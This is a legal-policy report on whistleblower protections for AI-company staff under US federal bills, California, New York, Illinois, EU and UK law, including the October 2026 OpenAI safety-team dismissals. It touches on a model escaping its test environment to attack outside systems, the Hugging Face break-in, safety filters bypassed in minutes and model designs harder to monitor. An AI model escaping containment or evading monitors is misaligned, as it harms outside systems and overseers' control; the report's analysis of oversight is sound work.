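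The phrase "lawful act" could also cause trouble for honest whistleblowers. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who report suspected lawbreaking, but not to people who report dangers that break no law. A company might therefore argue that an employee who showed a regulator a secret test result broke trade secret law, so the report was not a lawful act. A judge might reject that argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but an express immunity for danger reports would be safer.

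The bill would also create litigation costs. It covers every industry and any federal violation related to AI, so employees with ordinary grievances could add an AI claim. For example, a bank employee facing dismissal might first complain about the bank's lending software. Double back pay and jury trials would give such employees more leverage. The reasonable-belief test should stop the weakest claims, and an employer can still win by proving that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Even so, the bill would probably produce many lawsuits unrelated to severe risks. Congress could reduce their number by limiting the bill to companies that develop advanced models, but it would then lose reports from the businesses that use those models.

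### Other routes through Congress

Congress has passed several recent whistleblower laws unanimously or without controversy, including the Taxpayer First Act, which protects people who report tax fraud, according to the National Law Review. AI bills have moved more slowly. Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lawmakers have therefore looked for larger bills that they could attach whistleblower protections to.

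| Proposal | Stage in early December 2026 | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in both chambers in 2025 | Reports of federal violations, security lapses and poorly handled dangers |
| Senate amendment 6115 to the defence bill | Filed in June; not known to be in a final bill | Nearly identical to the Act |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June | Reports of federal violations only |
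| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | None known |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | None known |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | None known |

Grassley and Coons filed the defence bill amendment because Congress passes a defence bill every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. They also credited the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covered contractors.

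But filing an amendment is easy. Senators filed well over a hundred amendments to the same bill in June, and the Congressional Record lists one after another as "ordered to lie on the table", which means that the Senate may take it up later but has not agreed to. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Amendment 6115 could become law only if the Senate adopted it or negotiators wrote it into the text that both chambers finally approve.

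### The Great American AI Act and California's protections

Obernolte also helped write a much weaker version. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a section that would bar AI companies from retaliating against employees or contractors who report a violation of federal AI law. The remedies are like those in S. 1792, whose House companion Obernolte had sponsored a year earlier. But the draft would not protect people who report a danger that breaks no law.

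Bullock calls this a serious defect. He argues that the section would add little because state laws, including California's, already protect people who report lawbreaking. That is largely right for employees in California, but the draft would help contractors, whom section 1102.5 excludes. It would also give companies new federal duties, such as following a published safety framework, so more conduct would count as lawbreaking. Trahan's office told Bullock it might be willing to strengthen the section.

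The draft could do more harm through preemption, the rule that federal law can override state law on the same subject. For three years, it would block any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but not generally applicable laws, common-law remedies or laws on the use or deployment of AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

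California's section 1102.5 would almost certainly survive because it applies to employers in general. The draft would almost certainly end SB 53's duties to publish and follow a safety framework, since it aims to replace them, and employees could then no longer report breaches of those duties. But the draft imposes similar federal duties, and section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations, so most employees would lose little once the federal duties took effect. There could be a gap in protection if the state duties ended before the federal ones began.

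SB 53's protection for danger reports is the hardest case. No court has interpreted the phrase "specifically regulating" in a preemption clause. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. He thinks a state law would probably be preempted if it mainly regulated development, or if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop models.

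By that test, SB 53's whistleblower sections have a good chance of surviving, because a company can refrain from firing a whistleblower without changing how it trains a model. But the sections apply only to frontier developers, and a court would find the rest of the law preempted. A company that had fired someone could therefore argue preemption as a defence, and the employee might spend years contesting it before a court considered the dismissal.

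If the company won that argument, the employee would have no other protection, because the draft's own whistleblower section does not cover reports of dangers. A law meant to improve federal oversight of AI would then have removed the main protection for the people best placed to warn about catastrophic risks. Preemption would also stop states from passing better laws on AI development. Bullock worries most about losing the stronger laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. The blocked laws might include a California law extending protection for danger reports to all staff, if a court treated it as regulating AI development.

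Congress could prevent all this with one sentence exempting state whistleblower laws from preemption. S. 1792 contains no preemption clause, and a coalition of whistleblower groups wrote to Congress in December 2025 to support the bill and oppose preemption. Other campaigners have given whistleblower protections lower priority. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a broad coalition urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. But it listed whistleblower protections among measures that "deserve Congress's attention", not in the minimum it expected from a federal law. Lawmakers could reasonably conclude that these groups would accept a federal law without them.

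### The newest bills and the White House accord

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes as the "frontier-oversight core" of their draft. The bill seems to omit the draft's whistleblower section. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a summary from the sponsors that covers safety frameworks, audits, incident reports and risk assessments, but not protection for employees. The 22 definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) do not include a whistleblower or a covered employee.

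Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two rival bills: the SAFE AI Act, a draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy in the House, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues compare the three on testing, licensing and liability, and mention no whistleblower terms in any of them. This is weak evidence that the bills contain none, since a clause could easily be left out of a short newsletter. They also report that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

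These bills could still help whistleblowers indirectly. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make it a federal requirement for large developers to comply with their published frameworks. Any employee in California could then report a breach under section 1102.5, and S. 1792, if it passed too, would extend this to contractors and other states. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with a "cyber weapon", which SB 53's definition leaves out. Companies would therefore have a legal duty to manage more of the risks that worry safety staff.

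The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An employee with a concern could raise it in person with an official who already understood the model, which might be far less daunting than writing to an attorney general. But the company might notice who talked to the evaluators, so protection from retaliation would be at least as important as it is now. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

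The White House accord of September 2026 is not known to mention whistleblowers. Its commitment to outside auditors would give more people a chance to notice problems, but many of them would work for audit firms, so they would face the same risk as other outside testers. Because the accord is voluntary, a fired employee could not use it to ask the Labor Department for their job back, as they could under a whistleblower statute, even if the companies had promised not to retaliate.

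### What lapses in January 2027

Bills that have not become law expire when a Congress ends, and the current one ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce S. 1792, H.R. 3460, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act under new numbers. The discussion drafts have no formal status, and their sponsors would have to introduce them in the new Congress. Amendment 6115 will also lapse unless its text becomes part of a defence bill that passes before the current Congress ends.

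Sponsors often reintroduce the same text in the next Congress. Democrats will take over the majority in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*), and S. 1792 has had sponsors from both parties from the start. But unless the amendment passes as part of the defence bill, an AI worker who discovers a danger at a company that has broken no law will begin 2027 with protection that depends largely on the state where they work.

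## How would New York, Illinois and the European Union treat the same report?

New York already gives workers in every industry much of what the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give AI workers nationally. Section 740 of its labor law forbids employers from punishing workers for reporting a practice they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". An engineer in a company's Manhattan office can therefore safely report some dangers that a colleague in San Francisco working on the same model cannot.

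### New York's general law

The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (2022) sets no minimum number of victims and protects people whether or not finding problems is part of their job. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, an earlier version required an actual violation of law, so a worker who misread the law could lose protection. The current version requires only a reasonable belief.

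LawAI contrasts section 740 with SB 53's threshold of more than 50 victims, and writes that New York covers significant harm to even a single person. That may be slightly too broad, because the danger has to be to the "public" health or safety, and a court could decide that a risk to one identifiable person is not public. But New York's wording would easily cover a model that might disable one hospital's systems, a case that is hard to bring under SB 53's threshold.

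Section 740 also protects former employees and freelancers who have no employees of their own. A freelancer hired to attack a model and find its weaknesses could report what they found. Staff of an outside evaluator such as METR have weaker protection, because the report must concern a practice of "the employer", which for them is METR.

The permitted recipients include members of Congress and their staff, state legislators, courts, police, prosecutors and any federal, state or local agency. CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, would count because the definition does not require an agency to have regulatory powers. Journalists are not included.

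The main drawback for early warning is that workers generally have to tell the company first. Before going to a public body, a worker must make a good-faith effort to raise the problem with a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct it. The law waives this step in five situations:

1. There is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.
2. The worker reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy evidence or conceal the problem.
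3. The practice could reasonably be expected to endanger a child's welfare.
4. The worker reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm.
5. The worker reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not fix it.

This rule has some merit, because a company can usually fix a fault in its own model faster than an official can, and many whistleblowers start inside anyway. But the company learns who is worried before any official hears about the problem. The exception for imminent danger is also riskier than it looks. Unlike three of the other exceptions, it does not mention the worker's reasonable belief, so a company could argue that a worker who skipped the supervisor and turned out to be wrong about the danger has no protection. Someone who has already raised the problem and met a refusal has a much stronger claim to protection.

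A worker has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay compensation for lost wages, benefits and "other remuneration", which a worker could argue includes equity. It can add punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. The law also counts a threat to report someone to the immigration authorities as retaliation. A worker whose case has no basis in law or fact may have to pay the employer's legal fees.

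### What the RAISE Act left out

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section. The original bill had one, but lawmakers removed it in an amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and its final version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

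This omission harms New York employees less than it would have harmed Californians, because section 740 already has a danger standard. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves rights under other laws intact and creates duties much like those in SB 53. From January, a New York employee who reasonably believes the company has breached one of these duties can report it under section 740.

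The RAISE Act may give employees slightly more to report than SB 53 does. It requires a large developer's safety framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each listed risk, while SB 53 requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. If New York enforces this difference, companies will have to make more specific promises, and employees will more easily see when a company breaks one.

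New York employees lack some useful provisions of SB 53. The RAISE Act does not require companies to provide an anonymous internal channel or give directors quarterly reports of employees' concerns. Section 740 forbids retaliation but does not expressly forbid contracts that appear to rule out a report, which were the main subject of the complaint against OpenAI.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will take reports of critical safety incidents from companies and the public. It must review reports from companies, but the law says only that it "may" review those from the public. An insider could use the public form to report an incident that has already happened. To warn of a future danger, the insider would have to send the office an ordinary letter, which section 740 would protect.

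### Illinois

Illinois passed the third broad state law on frontier AI and the first to require independent yearly audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor for another year after that, so employees will have fewer violations to report in 2027 than in later years.

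The whistleblower section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows SB 53, with the same definition of a covered employee, the same catastrophe threshold and the same required anonymous channel. One difference is that covered employees in Illinois may report a danger to the state emergency agency that receives the companies' incident reports. California, oddly, protects danger reports only if they go elsewhere.

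For most employees, Illinois's older Whistleblower Act matters more than the new law. It protects any employee who reports a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" to a government agency, a supervisor, a company officer or a board member. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that the danger exists. The Act could therefore protect a product engineer in Chicago with no safety role who reports a danger, while in San Francisco SB 53 would protect only safety staff who report it. The new law also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making reports under the older Act, so the ban covers much more than reports of catastrophic risks.

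Lawmakers also added a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that could be surprisingly broad. It bars employers from punishing an employee who, in good faith, reveals a breach of the AI law or threatens to do so. Unlike the Act's main provisions on reports of danger and lawbreaking, it does not specify who must receive the information. Read literally, it would protect an employee who told a newspaper that the company had published false test results. A court might well decide that lawmakers intended something narrower, so relying on the sentence before a court has ruled would be rash. Still, it comes closer than any other American law discussed here to protecting an AI employee who goes public.

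Other parts of the law are less helpful to whistleblowers. It exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, but the exemption refers to reports "made under Section 30", presumably by mistake, because the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. Until lawmakers correct this, a whistleblower has to hope that another exemption keeps the report confidential. The law also gives individuals no right to sue and does not list retaliation among the violations that carry fines, so an employee punished for reporting would have to rely on the older Whistleblower Act for a remedy.

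An earlier Illinois bill would have counted contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks as employees. The law that passed covers only employees, as SB 53 does. No leading AI company has its headquarters in Illinois, so for now these protections will cover relatively few people who work on frontier models.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

European law protects many more kinds of people, and sometimes lets them go public, but it covers only reports about breaches of law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, requires each member state to pass a law that meets a common minimum standard. All of them had done so by July 2025, according to a guide for AI whistleblowers by Koivula and Koch. But the European Commission found in 2024 that several of these laws fell short of the directive, including on protection from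 retaliation, so a worker's protection still depends partly on the country.

The Directive covers almost anyone who learned of a breach through work: employees, the self-employed, contractors, subcontractors, suppliers, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and people who have left. It should therefore reach the outside evaluators whom most American laws miss. It also protects people who help the whistleblower report, and colleagues or relatives whom the employer might punish instead. The protection for helpers covers only individuals, so a non-profit that advises a whistleblower gets none.

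In the European Union, companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the whistleblower within three months what it has done. Each EU country must also name public authorities that workers can report to directly, and these have three months to reply, or six in exceptional cases. A worker can use either route or both at once and, unlike in New York, does not have to warn the company first.

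The Directive protects someone who goes to the press or the public in three situations:

- They have already made a report, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time allowed.
- They reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- They have reasonable grounds to fear that the authority would expose them to retaliation or is colluding with the company.

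Member states have written these rules differently, and Koivula and Koch describe going public as a last resort. The first rule is probably also good for the authorities, because the risk that a whistleblower will go to the press after three months without an answer gives them a strong reason to respond.

The Directive began to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act on August 2, 2026. Before that, a worker had to fit the problem into an area that the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who finds that a powerful general-purpose model has inadequate cybersecurity, in breach of Article 55 of the AI Act.

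The Directive has no danger standard, but this matters less than it would in the United States because Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignores a serious danger may well be breaking the law. A worker may also report a company for trying to evade the purpose of the rules, even if it has followed their wording. The worker may disclose a trade secret if doing so is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest.

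Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the EU's protection covers risks that arise solely from a company's internal use of a model, the risks outsiders are least likely to see. The worker also needs a connection to EU law. Someone based in the EU on a foreign contract qualifies, as does someone elsewhere on an EU contract, but an engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract does not.

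### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the Commission, opened its own channel for insiders on November 24, 2025, as Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025) reported. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to people with a professional connection to a company whose models or systems the AI Office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous.

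Unlike an anonymous letter, a secure inbox lets the office ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. An official who receives half of a test log can ask for the other half. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide within fourteen whether the case falls within its powers. It then has three months, or exceptionally six, to report on what it has done. Members of the public have a separate channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires a name and contact details.

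The tool accepts some reports that the Directive does not protect. According to guidance from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which Koch founded, it takes reports about possible breaches and other activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust. A worker who reports a danger that breaches no EU law has only the office's promise of confidentiality. Koivula and Koch expect a report to a national authority to give the strongest protection, since national authorities can pass a case on to Brussels.

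The San Francisco engineer can also use the tool, but at greater risk. If the company found out, California's section 1102.5 would probably not protect the engineer, because it covers only breaches of American law and the AI Act is European. The engineer would do better to check whether the same conduct also breaches SB 53 and, if so, report that breach to a Californian official.

The Commission is not known to have published figures on how often people use the tool. AI CERTs' *EU Whistleblower Tool Boosts AI Act Enforcement*, a page from a company that sells AI certifications, found none in early 2026. It states that the Commission's similar tool under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates a few very large platforms, received 20 reports in 2024. The source is weak and the two laws differ, so the number is at best a hint that such channels receive few reports at first.

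### The United Kingdom

Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so British law also matters. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One of these is a likely danger to even one person's health or safety.

The simplest option for workers is to tell their employer. To go straight to a public body, they normally have to choose a "prescribed person", meaning a person or body on a government list, and the report must concern a subject that person or body covers. Members of Parliament are on the list, but the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, is not known to be. To be protected, a worker who warned the Institute would have to meet stricter conditions, such as having already told their employer much the same thing.

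### One report under five sets of rules

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer is testing a new model. She concludes from the logs that it could escape its test environment and attack outside systems, though it has done neither so far. She tells her manager, and the company reviews her evidence and decides she is wrong. An OpenAI tester might have been in a similar position before the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

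| Law | Is her report protected? | To whom may it go? | What if she is a contractor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older federal law | Perhaps, if the company is a federal contractor; otherwise only if it misled investors | Danger: Congress, an inspector general, contract officials, law enforcement, a court or an internal investigator. Fraud: the SEC | Covered if a subcontractor employs her; doubtful if she is a freelancer |
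| SB 53 | Yes, if she is a covered employee and reasonably fears a catastrophe; any employee may report a broken safety framework | Danger: attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague who can investigate. Violation: any government agency or a supervisor | Not covered, unless a court treats her as an employee |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Probably, as a failure to respond appropriately to a danger | Attorney general, regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor | Covered |
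| New York section 740 | Probably, as a danger to public safety | A supervisor, then almost any public body, including Congress | Covered if she is a freelancer with no employees; doubtful if she works for a testing firm |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Perhaps, if she reasonably believes that the company breached the AI Act | The company, a national authority or the AI Office; in some cases the public | Covered |

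The EU's wide protection may help her less with this report than New York's much older labor law, partly because the company honestly disagrees with her about the danger. In New York she needs only a reasonable belief that the danger is real, and an expert can reasonably hold that belief even if her managers do not. Under EU law she has to believe that the company broke a rule, and a company that examined her evidence carefully and disagreed may have done what the AI Act requires. She would have a stronger case if the review was superficial. The model is also still in testing, so she faces the uncertainty about internal use.

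Under the federal bill, the disagreement would help her in one respect, because the company has had its chance to respond and could not argue that her report came too early to describe a failure. It would argue instead that a review was an appropriate response, and a court would have to decide what "appropriately" means.

She also has to explain what the attack would do. A model that breaks into a software company and copies its files has not obviously endangered public health or safety, which is the test in New York and in the federal contractor statutes. Her report would be much more likely to be protected if she could show that the model had found a way into the kind of system that hospitals or power companies use. The federal bill is broader because it also covers dangers to national security. SB 53 is the hardest to satisfy because of its catastrophe threshold. If the company's framework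 promised secure test environments and she can show that this one was not secure, she should report the broken promise instead.

If she works in San Francisco, she might ask a colleague in the New York office to make the report for her. Section 740 does not require first-hand knowledge, so the colleague could study the logs, form a reasonable belief, raise the problem with a supervisor and then write to a member of Congress. The colleague would probably be safe, but the San Francisco employee might not be, because SB 53 protects a danger report to a co-worker only if the co-worker is a covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

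## Would the protections hold for an employee who is dismissed?

A law against retaliation gives employees a legal claim after they are fired, but it does not stop a company from firing them. The claim may take years to resolve. No court appears to have decided such a claim under SB 53 yet, so the best guides are the law's wording and the record of older laws with similar wording.

### How a retaliation claim works

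Suppose the virologist from the SB 53 example emails her manager that colleagues can get past the new filter in minutes, hears nothing, and writes to California's attorney general. Six weeks later the company fires her, saying she broke company rules by copying confidential test logs to her own laptop. She admits copying them.

She first has to show that she made a protected report, which should be easy on these facts. She also needs evidence that the people who fired her knew about a report or suspected one, and her email to the manager should be enough. Using only the company's anonymous channel would have made retaliation less likely but harder to prove, because the company could argue that nobody knew who wrote the report, so it cannot have been a reason to fire her.

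A dismissed employee can complain to the state labor commissioner, generally within one year, or sue directly, probably within three years. But SB 53 does not ban arbitration clauses, and federal law usually requires courts to enforce them. If her contract contains one, the company may be able to move the case to a private arbitrator.

The main dispute will be over why the company fired her. SB 53 uses the contributing-factor test, so she has to show only that her report probably played some part in the decision, even if the copied logs played a larger one. If she does, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

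Clear and convincing evidence is a much higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company would have fired anybody who copied those logs. Under the usual standard the company would win, but under SB 53 it should lose. The company could strengthen its case by showing that it had fired other people for copying logs when they had reported nothing, or that it had begun investigating her before she sent the email.

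California law also helps employees who are dismissed soon after making a report. Since 2024, the Labor Code has presumed retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of certain protected activities, though the employer can rebut the presumption. This seems to cover reports of lawbreaking, but SB 53's section on danger reports has no such presumption. The virologist would therefore be wise to look for a promise in the safety framework that the company has broken, and to report that as well.

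The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, written before SB 53 passed, objects that even the contributing-factor test is hard to meet without the employer's internal messages. Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, workers only have to show that they made a report and then suffered harm, and the employer must prove that the two are unconnected. The objection is fair. An American employee who sues can usually force the company to hand over relevant messages, but she has to find a lawyer and start the case before she knows what they contain.

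New York's section 740 has no contributing-factor rule. Federal courts there have generally applied the test used in discrimination cases, which keeps the burden of proof on the worker throughout. So New York's broader protection for danger reports may be harder to enforce after a dismissal.

### Does the company have to mean harm?

Companies often fire people for mixed or unclear reasons, and a manager may believe a dismissal was not a punishment. The US Supreme Court dealt with this in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed bonds for UBS, a Swiss bank, and had to certify that his views were independent. He told his supervisor that traders at the bank were pressing him to write more favourable reports. UBS fired him in February 2012 and said it was cutting costs.

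Murray sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, and in 2017 a jury awarded him about $900,000. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. It held that an employer breaks the law if the report contributed to the dismissal, even if the employer had no ill will toward the whistleblower and thought he might be happier in another job.

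A manager at an AI company may honestly stop trusting a colleague with secrets after the colleague writes to the attorney general. Under *Murray*, the manager's sincerity is no defence if the loss of trust comes from a protected report.

*Murray* does not bind Californian courts on SB 53, but they already followed a similar rule. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the state's supreme court held that an employee suing under section 1102.5 need not prove that the employer's stated reason was false. SB 53 repeats the burden-of-proof rule from that case almost word for word, so the virologist can admit that she copied the logs and still win. *Murray* would apply more directly to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, because the bill and Sarbanes-Oxley take their burden-of-proof rules from the same airline law.

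### What a court can order, and when

Murray's case also shows how slow these claims can be. After the Supreme Court ruled for him, the appeals court found a different fault in the jury instructions and ordered a new trial in February 2025, thirteen years after UBS fired him. Most claims end much sooner because the parties settle, but settlements usually keep the details private, so officials may learn little from them.

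SB 53 offers a faster remedy by letting a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. The employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must also consider whether the dismissal would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force if the company appeals. LawAI counts the court's power to issue these orders among the law's strengths, and an order could in principle return the virologist to her job within weeks.

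Judges may be reluctant to go that far. The company would argue, with some justification, that it cannot give access to dangerous test results to someone it accuses of copying them. A judge might instead order the company to keep paying her and let her shares keep vesting. This would protect her from most of the financial loss, but she could not warn anyone about new test results because she would not see them.

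If a dismissed employee wins her case, she can recover lost pay and legal costs, and perhaps compensation for distress. The company may also owe a civil penalty of up to $10,000 if it breached section 1102.5. That is at most 0.002% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, since the threshold for that category is $500 million.

The penalty also looks small compared with what a dismissed employee loses. Ganz and Koch's figures imply that the median Anthropic engineer earns roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity. If an engineer's shares vest evenly over four years and the company fires her after one year, she loses about $735,000 to $950,000 in unvested equity, even if the share price never rises. Unlike the threats in OpenAI's old exit agreements, this loss requires no special clause, because unvested shares normally lapse when someone leaves.

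LawAI calls the penalty meagre but notes that damages could deter companies more. How much more depends largely on the employee's unvested equity. She would argue that she would have stayed and received the shares. The company would reply that it could have ended her employment at any time for another reason, and that nobody knows what a private company's shares will be worth. If a court counted the equity, a single case could easily cost over a million dollars. That is still a small sum for a frontier developer, which may be more afraid of the publicity and of being forced to release its internal messages.

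### The three dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

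OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, a week later, the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told reporters that each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a research leader's internal memo: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not published details of any violation.

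OpenAI reportedly checked the personal phones of the three safety researchers it dismissed, as Constantin recounts, and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then working at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had joined METR in examining OpenAI's records of the break-in. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The company had some reason to worry about security, since one of its engineers had been arrested before the dismissals for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

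The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. They gave their side in a letter of October 8 to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He says he followed the company's policies as they then stood, while OpenAI was still working out its rules for the investigation.
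- Balesni was trying to broker an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing materials. He says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups.
- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting and, by her account, failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

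They also deny being the source of an article in The Information, a technology news site, about a model design that is supposedly harder to monitor. They point out that the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs.

The two accounts may be closer than they first appear. Balesni evidently did share some material outside the company, and the two sides disagree partly about whether it was sensitive and who had approved it. Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI can't show what the researchers sent, and the researchers can't show what they left out. Koch stresses that OpenAI fired the three two days after its president signed the White House accord, which included a promise to work with outside evaluators. The timing is awkward for the company, but it does not show why OpenAI dismissed them.

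The House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI about its poor monitoring, led by Greg Casar of Texas, also asked about the dismissals in that letter, dated October 29. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They set a deadline of November 13, but no public reply has come to light, and there is no sign that the researchers have sued.

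The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November over the break-in, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its internal policies. The case rests on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, so it would not decide whether the dismissals were lawful. But it gives other employees a better reason to believe that poorly monitored testing is illegal, which would help them claim protection under section 1102.5.

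### Why talking to METR was not a protected report

Even if Korbak's account is entirely correct and OpenAI fired him for how he talked to METR, the firing alone would probably not break SB 53. The law protects reports to authorities and inside the company, not to outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research. Section 1102.5 would not help either, since it covers outside reports only if they go to public bodies. An employee fired for sending the same evidence to the attorney general could have a good claim if the evidence showed a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

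The three might have a claim if they had also raised concerns inside OpenAI. Two of them investigated the break-in, and Balesni and Korbak also studied whether humans could still monitor the company's models, so they were very likely covered employees. If one of them had told a manager that poor monitoring created a catastrophic risk, or that OpenAI was breaking its safety framework, SB 53 would have protected that report, even though raising such problems was part of their jobs. They would then have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal.

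Their letter does not identify a report of that kind. In it, they describe research, negotiations and open disagreement, and say all of it was normal at OpenAI until the company fired them. If that is right, it would be useful evidence on causation. If colleagues who had raised no concerns handled information in the same way and kept their jobs, OpenAI would struggle to prove that it would have fired the dismissed employees anyway. But if OpenAI can document repeated breaches of clear rules, it may well win even under the demanding standard. The public evidence doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

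Legislators had a reason to leave evaluators off the list. A company has to control where its secrets go, and an employee could call almost any friend at a research group an evaluator. A narrower rule could protect what employees tell an evaluator the company has appointed, about the subject of the evaluation. This gap in protection will matter more as companies hire the outside auditors they promised under the accord. A company could dismiss staff for answering an auditor's questions frankly, and the audits will be less useful if staff worry about that.

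### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The only detailed account of Aschenbrenner's dismissal is his own, as thezvi also cautions in *OpenAI #8*.

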